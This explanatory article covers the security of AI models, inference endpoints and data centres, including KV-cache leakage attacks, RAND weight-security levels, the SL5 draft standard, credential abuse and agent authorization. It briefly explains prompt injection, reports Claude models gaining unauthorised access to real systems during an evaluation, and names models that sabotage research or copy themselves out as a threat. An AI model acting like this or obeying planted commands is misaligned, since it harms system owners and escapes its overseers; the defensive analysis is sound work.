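# Securing AI systems: protecting models, inference endpoints and infrastructure, and using AI for cyber defence

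## What an AI system consists of and how it can be attacked

AI security is the branch of computer security that deals with trained AI models, the data people send to them and the machines that run them. *Security & Privacy*, a chapter of the online textbook MLSysBook, defines it as protection of all three "from unauthorized access, manipulation, or disruption". Most of its methods come from ordinary server and network security.

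A language model is stored as a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, which the developer produces through training, a long and expensive computation over large amounts of text. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without its owner. A model with 405 billion parameters takes up about 810 gigabytes, according to *Architecture Overview*, part of the documentation for vLLM, a widely used program for running models. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a Chinese model whose weights anyone may download, has 552 billion parameters, according to Franzen's *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts* (VentureBeat, 2026). DeepSeek publishes the weights in an 8-bit format, so they take up roughly 550 gigabytes and fit on a portable drive.

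Inference means running a trained model to produce answers. The computation runs on specialised chips called accelerators, usually graphics processing units (GPUs). Anyone with a suitable machine can run inference privately, so Modular's *What is LLM inference* distinguishes it from serving, which is everything else a reliable public service needs. Customers reach such a service through an inference endpoint, the network address where a model accepts requests and returns answers.

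### The path of a request

A coding assistant on a programmer's laptop sends requests to the endpoint of a model in a data centre. Each request contains the programmer's question, the conversation so far and often parts of their files. A dishonest endpoint operator would receive all of this. SANS ISC's *The Coding-Agent Trap* describes a case from August 2026 involving a honeypot, a decoy system that security researchers put online to observe attackers. Somebody mistook the decoy for a real model endpoint and offered it to others as part of a "free" model service. The decoy then received a genuine coding session, including its history, output from the user's file system and a list of the tools on the user's machine. It did not trigger any of those tools, but a malicious operator could have tried to.

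At a legitimate endpoint, a request first reaches an API server. *Life of an inference request (vLLM V1)* (Yucesoy and Li, 2025) traces this path through the vLLM software. The server checks the API key, a secret string that the customer's program sends, but only if the operator has turned the check on. An attacker who gets past this point can use the model for free. Large deployments add a front end that distributes work over many machines. In NVIDIA's *Dynamo Architecture Flow*, the front end validates each request, prepares its text for the model and routes it to a worker. An intruder on the front-end machine could therefore read every prompt that passes through it.

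The serving software then splits the text into numbered word fragments called tokens and combines requests from several customers into one batch to keep the accelerators busy. Yucesoy and Li give an example with three requests of 3, 5 and 12 tokens and room for 10 tokens in each pass. The scheduler takes the two short requests whole and 2 tokens of the long one, leaving the remaining 10 for later passes. Data from different customers therefore sit in the same memory. The software also keeps intermediate results in a store called the KV cache, so that it does not have to reprocess earlier text for every new token. It divides this store into numbered blocks and records in a table which blocks belong to which request.

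A wrong entry in that table can hand one customer's conversation to another. In *Here is a GIFT*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this by using a known flaw in older versions of vLLM to run their own code inside the serving software and make every request read the blocks of the first one. Two test users introduced themselves as Alice and Bob, and the model greeted both as Alice. The team also counted 31 reported vulnerabilities in vLLM's 146,000 lines of code and 18 in the 2.4 million lines of PyTorch, a library that much AI software depends on. Such counts depend on how hard people have looked as well as on code quality. An attacker may not need to break in. *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (2026) reports automated tests that sent many valid requests at once, using only documented features. These requests alone broke the isolation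 between cached data and caused outages in vLLM and a similar program, SGLang.

The scheduler sends the batch to the accelerators. One worker process controls each GPU, loads its share of the weights and does the arithmetic. In vLLM's example, the 810-gigabyte model is split across 16 GPUs, with about 50 gigabytes on each. The weights are in usable form at this stage, so an attacker who controls the workers can copy them. The GPUs also hold customers' data, which hardware faults can expose. *BlockJack* (2026) presents an attack that uses memory faults to corrupt the block table, so that a request reads another user's cached data. The attack leaked the victim's text in tests on seven models. In reverse, it fed the attacker's text into the victim's request and covertly degraded the answers. Further experiments with Rowhammer, a technique that flips bits in memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring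 rows, supported the attack's feasibility on real hardware.

Each pass through the weights produces one new token for every request that has reached the answering stage. The serving software converts the token to text, streams it to the laptop and repeats the process until the answer is complete. An intruder on the return path could read or alter the answer. A customer with a valid account can also collect enough answers to train a rival model, a practice known as distillation.

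### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Computer security traditionally sorts such losses under three properties. Confidentiality means that only authorised parties can read something. Integrity means that nobody changes it without authorisation, and availability that authorised users can get at it when they need it. Applied to an AI service, the properties look like this:

| | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
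|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | No outsider can copy them | The weights in memory are the ones the owner approved | The accelerators can load them when needed |
| User data | No other customer or intruder can read prompts and answers | Nobody adds text to a conversation or removes it | Users can retrieve their own history |
| Service | Keys and internal settings stay secret | Answers come from the advertised model | Answers arrive in reasonable time |

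These properties can conflict. In 2023, a caching bug in ChatGPT showed some users the chat titles and histories of others, and OpenAI took the service offline to fix it, temporarily giving up availability to restore confidentiality, as Shi and colleagues recount. The relative importance of the properties also varies between systems. The weights of an open-weight model such as DeepSeek's are already public, so their confidentiality is irrelevant, but their integrity is just as important.

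Some losses do not involve an attacker. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) describes silent data corruption, in which a defective chip that factory testing missed gets a calculation wrong without any sign of an error. The paper also lists a deliberate attack on availability, in which an adversary designs inputs to consume as much computation as possible until the service slows down or stops.

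Whether a system counts as secure depends on its threat model, a statement of what is protected, from whom, and what the attacker is assumed to be able to do. RAND, a research institute, ranks attackers by capability for this purpose. Shi and colleagues built two versions of a defence that encrypts each customer's data under a separate key, and the versions differ mainly in their threat models. The first treats the serving software as untrusted but the operating system beneath it as trusted, and reduces throughput by at most 5 percent. The second treats the operating system as untrusted too, because a privileged administrator at a hosting company might want to collect customers' data for training. The reduction in throughput then rises to 7 percent, or 10.7 percent with a common method for speeding up answers. Neither version covers denial of service or leaks through indirect signals such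 as timing.

### The four zones of an AI data centre

Guo and Tomlinson wrote their analysis for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which published it in July 2026 as draft SP 800-239. The analysis adapts an earlier NIST scheme for supercomputers and divides the computing environment of an AI data centre into four zones.

- **The access zone** connects the data centre to the outside world. It contains the AI gateway, which receives requests, routes them, limits their rate and filters their content, as well as the machines that move large datasets in and out.
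- **The computing zone** holds the accelerators, their fast memory, the links between them and the software for training and inference.
- **The data storage zone** keeps training data and models, and the databases that some models consult before they answer.
- **The management zone** contains the tools with which administrators configure machines, manage identities, collect logs and watch for anomalies.

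The programmer's request enters through the access zone, is processed in the computing zone and may use storage. It does not need the management zone, which administrators use to reach a small controller on each server's motherboard. The controller can restart the machine or replace its firmware, the software that runs beneath the operating system, so an intruder in this zone would have unusual power.

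The boundaries between zones are not always clear. Where AI agents inside the data centre call models themselves, the gateway may sit in the computing zone. Guo and Tomlinson also class autonomous agents as potential insiders, alongside employees and contractors. The user, the model's owner and the data centre's operator are often three different parties, each with something to protect from the other two. The draft leaves the building, its power and cooling, and its staff to a separate NIST effort. Following the draft is voluntary for private companies, but the law firm Wiley Rein points out in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) that earlier NIST publications have ended up in government contracts.

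### Differences from ordinary software

Much of the value of an AI system is in the model's weights, which are stored in one file or a handful of files, and a thief who copies them has the model. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* recommends encrypting weights in storage and in transit. But accelerators cannot compute on encrypted weights at a useful speed, so the weights have to be decrypted in memory whenever the model runs. A popular service therefore keeps decrypted weights in memory around the clock on many machines.

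The service is also designed to answer strangers. When a customer asks a bank's server for an account statement, the server can check whether the account is hers. A prompt has no such object to check, and it is longer and more general than a conventional request. Guo and Tomlinson consider the usual checks on objects and functions often inadequate for AI interfaces. An attacker's questions may look exactly like a customer's, and the provider could not stay in business if it refused everyone unfamiliar.

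Finally, ordinary text can change what the system does, even if the code has no flaws. A language model receives instructions and data as one stream of tokens, whereas a carefully written conventional program can keep them apart. If an assistant reads a web page in which someone has planted a command, it may carry out the command as though its user had given it. This attack is known as prompt injection.

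### Security and safety

Security means resisting an adversary, while safety is the broader aim of avoiding harm from any cause, so a failure of safety is not always a failure of security. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during an evaluation. Anthropic had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking for the evaluation, and a misconfigured test environment let them reach the internet. These were safety failures for Anthropic because no outside attacker took part, though the owners of the affected systems still suffered a break-in. Better isolation of the test environment would have served both safety and security.

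### Theft, copying, tampering, credential abuse and misuse

A defence that stops one kind of attack on an AI system may do nothing against another, so calling the system simply secure or insecure is misleading.

Theft means that somebody obtains a protected file. There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of intruders taking the weights of a leading developer's best model. This is weak evidence of safety, because copying a file leaves the original in place and the owner may never notice. Other assets have been exposed. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent system broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and reached internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no sign of tampering with the company's public models, so the breach compromised confidentiality but apparently not integrity.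 Defences against theft restrict who can access a file and how much data can leave the developer's systems. The measures that Anthropic described in May 2025 include limits on outgoing bandwidth and a requirement that two people authorise certain actions.

Neither measure does much to stop someone copying a model through its answers, because the weights never move. In September 2026 three US agencies accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of extracting billions of tokens from American models over millions of interactions, according to MeriTalk. These answers go out through the model's normal interface, so a provider needs logs to recognise the pattern across many requests.

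In a tampering attack, the attacker changes the system and may steal nothing. Prime Intellect's *Notice regarding deepseek/deepseek-v4.1-flash, 8 to 10 November 2026* describes an intruder who replaced a model on the company's servers for about 53 hours. The replacement was a public copy of the same model that someone had altered to stop it refusing harmful requests. Prime Intellect later tested the altered weights and found that refusals had fallen from 98 to 1 on one set of 100 harmful prompts and from 198 to 0 on another set of 240. Scores on two tests of ability did not change, so a customer who monitored only the quality of the answers would have had no reason to suspect the replacement. Keeping the weights secret would not have helped, because both versions were free to download. The operator needed a way to verify which weights its machines had loaded.

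In credential abuse, attackers use a model at someone else's expense without altering it. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes a honeypot that the security company Symantec set up to pose as an unprotected AI service. It logged more than 127,000 outside requests, most of which were searches for model endpoints, attempts with stolen API keys or probes for exposed configuration files. One group sent the decoy its complete instructions for an attack agent, which was to use the hijacked model to find targets, steal databases and install cryptocurrency miners, running for up to 100,000 steps without human approval. These figures cover only attempts against a decoy, so they don't show how often such attacks succeed against real services. The usual remedy is to require a key and limit what a stolen one can do.

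If the same group had opened and paid for its own account, it would have passed every key check. This would be misuse, meaning harmful use of a model through access that the system accepts as valid. Defending against misuse requires examining what people ask and what the model answers. Anthropic's May 2025 measures treat this separately from the protection of weights. They use classifiers, which are programs that screen inputs and outputs and block a narrow class of dangerous information. Such filters protect only the traffic that passes through them. For eleven months, until April 2026, the company's filters against help with biological weapons did not run on conversations with its contractors. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* puts the number of these conversations at 133 million. Stronger protection of the weights would not have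 closed this gap, though the gap is not evidence that any contractor sought such help.

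## Security levels for model weights

A developer protecting its model weights has to decide which attackers to plan for, since measures that keep out a hobbyist will not keep out a foreign intelligence service. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) proposed a now widely used scale for this decision. It pairs five operational capacities (OC1 to OC5), which describe attacks, with five security levels (SL1 to SL5), which describe defences. For example, a system at SL3 can probably withstand an OC3 attack. The scale covers only the theft or copying of weights, not misuse by customers.

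### Attackers and the matching defences

An operational capacity describes a single operation, not the organisation behind it. A skilled hacker group counts as OC2 when it attacks without a particular target in mind, even if it could do much more. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study, reprint the definitions unchanged:

| Capacity | People and time | Budget | Starting position | Examples |
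|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited security expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access | Hobbyists; experienced hackers who attack at random |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal tools, no access | Individual professional hackers; capable groups on low-priority targets |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure but no access; or an insider with access and far fewer resources | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
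| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, one year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources, such as legal cover and intercepted communications | Many intelligence agencies and leading state-sponsored groups |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | The few operations that the most capable states prioritise most |

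The capacity levels are unevenly spaced. An OC5 operation has ten times the staff and a hundred times the budget of an OC4 operation, so a defence that withstands an intelligence agency's routine operations may fall far short against its top-priority ones. RAND estimates that the leading states can carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful at OC5. Insiders are in the same category as criminal groups because defending against either takes a similar investment, although some of the measures differ.

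RAND's benchmark for each level lists the measures it considers the minimum, and each level includes the measures from the levels below it. SL1 covers what most technology companies already do, such as multifactor authentication and regular software updates. At SL2, the company keeps the weights on servers and off laptops, outside reviewers examine its security, and guards control the data centre. RAND leaves insiders out of the SL2 threat model, but names them as one of the biggest risks to a company that stops at that level.

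SL3 adds protection against insiders. Fewer people have access to the weights, and they work through an interface that makes copying difficult. The company runs a programme to detect disloyal staff and pays an elite outside team to try to break in. It also needs two independent layers of security, in case one fails. SL4 requires four layers, and the company must also vet its investors. RAND doesn't trust software or general-purpose hardware at the critical points of the system, so specialised hardware has to enforce the rules there. SL5 requires eight layers. Nobody works near the weights unsupervised, and all copies except those in production use stay on a network with no outside connection.

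SL5 is defined in weaker terms than the lower levels. Systems at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" their attackers, whereas an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of its attackers. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

A company's security level also depends on its weakest area, since a thief needs only one route. Excellent software does not make up for a forgotten copy of the weights on a poorly protected server, or for an engineer who takes bribes.

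### How RAND found and rated the attacks

The benchmarks are based on a list of 38 attack vectors, or methods that bring a thief closer to the weights. They range from exploiting outdated software and stolen passwords to extortion, eavesdropping on a machine's electromagnetic emissions and armed break-ins. Some are cheap, such as a $180 USB cable that gives its owner remote control of any device it is plugged into.

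RAND's team compiled the list of attack methods from published sources and interviews with 32 experts, including 14 who worked at leading AI companies and six who held national security posts in government. The team included a method if they found evidence of real use, if most of the experts who commented on it considered it new but likely, or if several experts vouched, without public evidence, that attackers used it. A few of the most advanced methods are listed for the last reason, so outsiders cannot check them.

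The experts then scored each method from 1 (low feasibility) to 5 (high) for each of the five capacities. They saw draft scores, objected to those they thought wrong, and argued over the results at workshops. Some experts gave ranges or comments instead of figures, so the published numbers are RAND's summary of where opinion centred rather than averages. RAND overruled experts only when documented cases contradicted them.

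The scale adds measures against an attack method at the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 for that method. For eight methods, attackers score 1 at OC1 to OC3 and higher at OC4 or OC5. A company that prepares only for criminals can ignore these eight methods, but it would then be open to attack by states through any of them.

The scores are therefore structured expert judgement. Most experts commented on only a minority of the methods. Each score describes an attack on an average technology company with SL1 defences, so it doesn't give the odds against a company that has prepared. A method also counts as successful if it moves the thief closer to the weights, so its score isn't the probability of a complete theft, which would combine several methods.

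Agreement was good on ordinary hacking and on weaker attackers, but poor on physical intrusion, espionage through people, and what states can do. RAND suspects that its scores for states are too low, since most state operations never become public and states can reuse expensive tools against multiple targets. This is reasonable, but it also means that the evidence is weakest for SL4 and SL5, the most expensive levels.

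### A draft standard for SL5

In March 2025 a nonprofit group, the SL5 Task Force, set out to make the top level achievable. Its members include security staff from AI companies, government specialists and data-centre operators. A year later Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published version 0.1 of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They thank OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief, among others, but note that this does not imply endorsement.

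The standard is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls that US government agencies and many high-security organisations use. An overlay keeps the text of each control and fills in its blanks. For example, one control calls for access vestibules (small rooms with two interlocking doors) at locations that the organisation chooses. The task force specifies every entrance to and exit from the zones where protected information may be present. The current overlay is partial and contains the measures that take years to prepare. A complete version will build on an existing US Defense Department baseline.

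The choice of measures follows from the group's aim, which is to give AI companies the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029. A company that used this option should be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. The SL5 Task Force's page *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* gives three to six months. No company could put up the buildings, obtain the chips or vet the staff that quickly, so those preparations come first:

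- **Buildings.** The protected zones follow US rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence. They have radio shielding and no wireless devices, and windows only where safety codes insist on them.
- **Chips.** Accelerators must protect the model even from the computer they are plugged into. Current products fall short, and manufacturers need years to add such features, so AI companies have to approach them while a chip is still in design.
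- **Staff.** Employees fall into five tiers of sensitivity. Only the top tier may enter a protected zone unescorted, and two authorised people must be there at all times.

Within the isolated network, smaller weight enclaves with capped outgoing bandwidth hold the models themselves.

Thiergart and colleagues adopt RAND's OC5 attacker but extend RAND's SL5 to cover research code, the data that enter and leave the models, and sabotage and outages as well as theft. Their SL5 is meant for a company whose models are close to doing AI research without people. They expect such a company to earn more from its models' internal research than from selling access, which would make isolation easier to accept. Their threat model also includes models that try to sabotage research or copy themselves out, but they leave measures specific to those models for a later version.

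Several open questions could change the design. A private employer may not be able to vet its staff well enough without government clearances. Nobody has a reliable way to detect data that an adversary has crafted to corrupt a model, so the draft requires quarantine for all outside data and more research into detection. Thiergart and colleagues do not know whether encrypted long-distance links between data centres can withstand attacks by a leading state. If the links can't, large transfers would have to travel on encrypted physical media, and training one model across several sites might become impractical.

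### Levels for know-how

A developer's techniques and design knowledge for making AI systems better or cheaper, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call "algorithmic insights", are also worth stealing. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. Stolen weights give a thief one model that is useful immediately, while a stolen training method can improve every later model if the thief has the chips, data and engineers to apply it.

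Know-how is harder to contain than model weights. The weights of a leading model can run to terabytes, so their owner can keep them on a limited number of servers and watch for large transfers. An insight may take only a few sentences to explain. Participants in RAND's workshop pointed out that even the attention mechanism, the central idea behind today's language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call. Colleagues need to know an insight to use it, so it ends up in code, slides, chat messages and the memories of employees, who take it with them when they change jobs.

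The study defines five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, against the same five kinds of attack. It lists 44 attack vectors, most of them from the earlier work on weights. The six new ones include reading a screen over someone's shoulder and drawing information out of an employee in conversation. The ratings again come from experts, and the 20 in this study rated espionage through people as highly feasible even for the weakest attackers.

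The main defence is compartmentalisation, which means dividing knowledge so that few people hold much of it. At ISL2, this is an informal habit of sharing only with colleagues who need to know. At ISL3, each compartment has an official list of authorised people. At ISL4, each compartment also has its own encryption, and staff must accept strict rules on foreign travel and report certain relationships. At ISL5, nobody may belong to two of the most sensitive compartments, and the measures can include living quarters on site. AI researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different projects, so these rules would obstruct their work. The experts mostly agreed that the high levels were necessary to defend against states and very burdensome, but disagreed about whether the benefit justified the burden.

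A company may choose different security levels for its weights and its know-how, but a low level for know-how leaves a competent rival another way to catch up.

### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at SL3 or just below it. The newspaper cited two unnamed people familiar with the matter for the rating, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). Reuters could not independently verify the report.

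Brianna Rosen, who once worked on the National Security Council and has since looked into security at both companies, said on the record that neither fully met SL3. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said the companies could do much more and that the government should require it. Neuberger was giving a view on policy, so her statement doesn't add evidence for the rating.

Anthropic disputed the newspaper's description of the assessments and said that RAND had made them without access to its internal systems. The objection about access has some merit, because much of the SL3 benchmark concerns things that are hard to see from outside, such as how many employees can reach the weights and how closely the company monitors that access. An outside assessor could easily miss a good defence or a serious gap.

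According to Faisal, Anthropic conceded in its August 2026 risk report that its security was not good enough for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4, which it released in May 2025. It described sophisticated insiders, and states that chain together new zero-days (software flaws for which no fix exists yet), as "out of scope" for its current safeguards. It added that no leading developer met that bar.

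Anthropic excludes states, so it does not claim SL4. It also excludes "sophisticated" insiders, which could put it below SL3, because RAND's OC3 includes a disloyal senior researcher. Whether it does depends on whether "sophisticated" means only agents whom a foreign service has trained or recruited. Anthropic knows its own defences, so its admission is good evidence about its own security. It is weaker evidence about OpenAI and other competitors, whose systems Anthropic presumably cannot inspect. The rating of OpenAI therefore rests mainly on the unnamed sources and on Rosen.

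### The argument for SL5

If both companies are near SL3, they are two levels short of the top. The case for going all the way can be set out as follows:

1. Stolen weights come without the developer's safeguards.
2. Leading states will try to steal the weights of the most capable models.
3. Defences below SL5 will not stop them.
4. Stopping them is worth the cost.
5. Therefore, developers of the most capable models should reach SL5.

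The claim about safeguards is the best supported. A thief who runs the model on private machines escapes the developer's filters, logs and account bans. Training a model to refuse harmful requests adds little protection. The altered DeepSeek model on Prime Intellect's servers, for example, stopped refusing almost entirely. The thief also avoids the cost of training, which is most of the expense. In 80,000 Hours' *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, the lead researcher of RAND's 2024 study cited an estimate of $78 million for training GPT-4, OpenAI's best model of 2023, while running a large language model usually cost less than half a cent per 1,000 tokens.

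Even if all of this is true, one could object that theft gains little, because open-weight models catch up with the best closed ones within months and anyone who wants an unrestricted model can wait. The objection is strong for criminals and for models already on sale. It is weaker for a model that can do AI research, since a few months with such a model might produce a lasting lead. A good part of the case for SL5 depends on the forecast that research would speed up that much.

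States have stolen well-guarded designs before. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a talk, notes that China obtained many of the plans for the F-35 fighter, whose intellectual property alone had cost more than $50 billion. AI companies appear to expect similar attempts. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, reports that they are recruiting from American intelligence agencies. RAND counts one case, arguably two, in which a leading model's weights leaked permanently. The models came from Meta and Mistral, and RAND does not attribute either leak to a state.

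A state also has other ways to obtain the same capability. It can develop its own models, steal know-how or hire people who have it. Its companies can also use distillation. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that US security agencies accuse Chinese firms of doing this. These alternatives make a state less likely to spend $1 billion and several years on stealing one company's weights. They hardly change the likelihood of a $10 million attempt, which leading states can repeat many times a year. It is therefore safe to assume that states will try to steal weights, but much less safe to assume that they will mount OC5 attacks, the only ones that call for SL5.

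SL4 is by definition not meant to stop an OC5 operation, but RAND's experts disagreed more about which defences could stop one than about almost anything else. Some thought that the SL3 measures would be sufficient against every attacker, which would make SL5 unnecessary, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation, which would make SL5 futile. The historical record somewhat supports the second view, since RAND's list of victims includes American intelligence agencies and Iran's nuclear programme, both of which had strong reasons to protect themselves. Even a defence that might fail can be worthwhile, though, if it makes theft slower, riskier or easier to detect.

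Better security could slow the development of models. Rosen told the *Financial Times* that it would mean cutting systems off from outside networks, tightening control of suppliers and restricting what employees can see, as Mehta (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*. A company that isolated itself while its rivals did not might lose its lead, and with it the reason for protecting its weights so heavily. RAND's experts gave widely varying estimates of how much the strictest measures would reduce productivity, and no company has yet operated at SL5 to test them.

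Companies cannot provide some of this security on their own. RAND expects that reaching SL5 will probably require help from the national security community, and Thiergart and colleagues say that companies may need classified contracts or new legal authority to vet their staff properly. Rosen has asked the US government to share classified threat assessments and specialist expertise. Such help would make vetting easier, but companies would then depend on the state to determine who may work on their models.

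These objections weaken the case for running today's models at SL5. They weaken the case for SL4 much less, since it would address the most frequent state operations and both companies would have to reach it first anyway. There is also still a good case for starting on the buildings, chips and vetting that SL5 would require, because that work takes years and does not commit a company to isolating itself. The SL5 Task Force thinks that, on the present course, AI will probably be automating AI research before any company reaches SL5. Even a fully prepared company would need up to six months to switch over, and its newest model would have only the old protection until then.

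## Authentication at inference endpoints

Someone with a stolen credential for an inference endpoint can use the model without access to its weights. To prevent this, the operator has to establish who or what is making a request (authentication) and what that party may do (authorization). Identifying the person behind an account (attribution) is a separate and harder problem.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a case that shows how authentication, authorization and attribution differ. In spring 2026 a French-speaking hacktivist attacked European political parties, media and think tanks, and ran the campaign for a month entirely on stolen API keys. Authentication succeeded because the keys were genuine, and authorization succeeded because their owners were allowed to use the model. Only attribution failed, because the records attributed the hacktivist's activity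 to the keys' owners.

### API keys

When a request arrives, the endpoint looks up its API key and charges the matching account. The key is a bearer secret, which means that anyone who has the string can use it, because the endpoint checks nothing else. Encryption protects the key as it crosses the network, but every customer program that uses the key must be able to read it, and copies accumulate in configuration files, source code and logs.

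Attackers search these places systematically. One criminal in Anthropic's report downloaded 1.8 million Android apps, unpacked them and scanned the code for secrets. The hacktivist built a scanner that looked for API keys in public containers (packaged programs that others can download and run) and tested whether the keys worked. The campaign's software then rotated among the working keys so its traffic blended in with the owners' traffic.

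Customers can limit the damage from a stolen key by giving each program its own key, capping spending on each key and replacing keys regularly. Replacement helps only if the thief can no longer reach the place where the key is kept. Anthropic describes malicious programs that posed as popular AI tools, including its own Claude Code, and sent all the credentials on a victim's computer to the attackers. When a victim reset an account, the program collected the new session.

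### Stronger credentials

It is safer for the customer's program to send the long-lived secret to a separate authorization server instead of the endpoint. The server returns an access token, a signed string containing the account, the permissions and an expiry time. The endpoint checks the signature and the expiry time. If a token lasts an hour, a thief who copies it at a random moment has 30 minutes on average to use it. The endpoint often does not check each request with the authorization server, so a token cancelled early may keep working until it expires.

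Attackers can still do damage with a token that expires after an hour. In one of Anthropic's cases, attackers went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a company's cloud environment in about three hours. A one-hour token might have interrupted them, but attackers in these operations regularly use their first access to create new credentials that outlast the stolen one. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on how organisations can avoid exposing tokens to attackers.

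Services inside a data centre can authenticate each other without bearer secrets. In TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic, the server presents a certificate that links its name to a public key. It then signs data from the current connection to prove that it holds the matching private key. In mutual TLS, the client does the same, so a machine that runs the model can verify that a request comes from the operator's own front end. Neither side sends its private key, so an intruder who reads the logs can't find a credential to reuse.

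The drawback is that the operator has to issue, renew and withdraw a certificate for every service. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST concept paper (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), considers SPIFFE as one way to do this for AI agents. SPIFFE is a framework that issues and manages cryptographic identities for running programs.

A similar method protects tokens on the public internet. The client creates a pair of keys and sends the public one when it asks for a token, and the authorization server writes a fingerprint of that key into the token. With each request, the client sends the token and a fresh signature over the request's address, method and time. The endpoint accepts the request only if the signature was made with the key identified in the token. A thief who has copied only the token can't produce this signature, but one who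 controls the client's machine can, either by copying the private key or, if a security chip holds it, by making the chip sign for as long as the intrusion lasts.

Staff log in through browsers, where a fake login page can trick them into giving away a password and a one-time code. A hardware security key prevents this by signing a random challenge together with the website's address. The real site rejects a signature made for the fake page, and the private key never leaves the device. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic lists hardware keys, device authorization and hourly re-authentication for privileged cloud accounts among its controls. The company redacted caveats on six of the ten listed controls without identifying which six, so outsiders can't tell whether these have exceptions.

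Frequent re-authentication is useful because a successful login usually leaves a session token on the computer, and anyone who copies that token can typically use it. One extortion group copied more than 2,100 sets of such tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours. A Russian espionage group instead used device code phishing, in which the victim completes a genuine sign-in that authorises the attacker's device. The address check in a hardware key does not prevent this because the victim is on the real website.

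### Agents that act for a user

An agent that reads a user's calendar or edits their files needs the user's permission. If it had the user's password, it could reach everything in the account, and the logs would not distinguish its actions from the user's. OAuth, a standard in use for nearly two decades, lets the user grant narrower permissions, called scopes.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside tools and data, relies on OAuth. Suppose that a programmer asks an agent to summarise files on a company's MCP server, the program that makes the files available to models. Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the July 2026 version of the rules, the exchange goes roughly as follows:

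1. The agent's software asks for the files without a token. The server refuses, names the scope it needs, such as permission to read files, and indicates how to find its authorization server.
2. The software opens the programmer's browser at the authorization server. It passes along the scope, the address of the MCP server and a scrambled version of a random secret.
3. The programmer approves the request, and the authorization server returns a one-time code through the browser.
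4. The software exchanges the code for an access token and reveals the random secret. Somebody who intercepted the code could not redeem it without that secret.
5. The software sends the token with every request to the MCP server.

If the agent later tries to change a file, the server refuses again and specifies the extra scope needed, which the software can then request from the programmer. Each server must accept only tokens meant for it and may not pass them on to other services. Without these rules, someone with a token leaked from one server could use it to access others in the user's name.

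These protections have gaps. Authorization is optional in MCP, and servers that run as local programs on the user's machine follow different rules. WorkOS (2026), which sells login software, notes that developers still widely omit two required steps: naming the intended server when requesting a token, and having the server check that the token is meant for it. MCP tokens are also still bearer tokens, so a thief can use one until it expires, although only at one server and within the token's scope.

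The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, points out that an agent may work across several systems for a long time and need new privileges as it learns more. Under the July 2026 rules, when the software requests an additional scope, it also requests its earlier scopes again. This spares the user repeated prompts, but by the end of a long task the token may permit far more than the last step needs.

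NIST began work on agent identity in 2026. It published its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) in January. In February it launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative, which has agent authentication and identity as one of its three pillars, according to the consultancy IDMWorks. Booth and colleagues published their concept paper the same month. They propose to explore ways to give agents identities distinct from those of humans, link each agent to the user it acts for, and log what it does.

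Their paper leaves open how a company can give an agent least privilege when nobody can predict what the agent will have to do, and whether a user is authorised to see the result when an agent combines data from several sources. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, and NIST plans a demonstration project. The project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (SI stands for "Super Intelligence", the page's term for AI), still invites comments. The first phase would cover agents inside companies and leave out external agents from untrusted sources, which are a harder case for a public endpoint.

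The OAuth group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the standard, is also asking whether old assumptions still hold when software acts with less human involvement, as Flanagan (2026) reports in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*. Flanagan (2026), in *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?*, compares three proposals. Two were developed independently but are both called AAuth. One of these would extend OAuth, and the other is feeding into work at the OpenID Foundation, another standards body. The third comes from an IETF group that deals with the identity of running programs.

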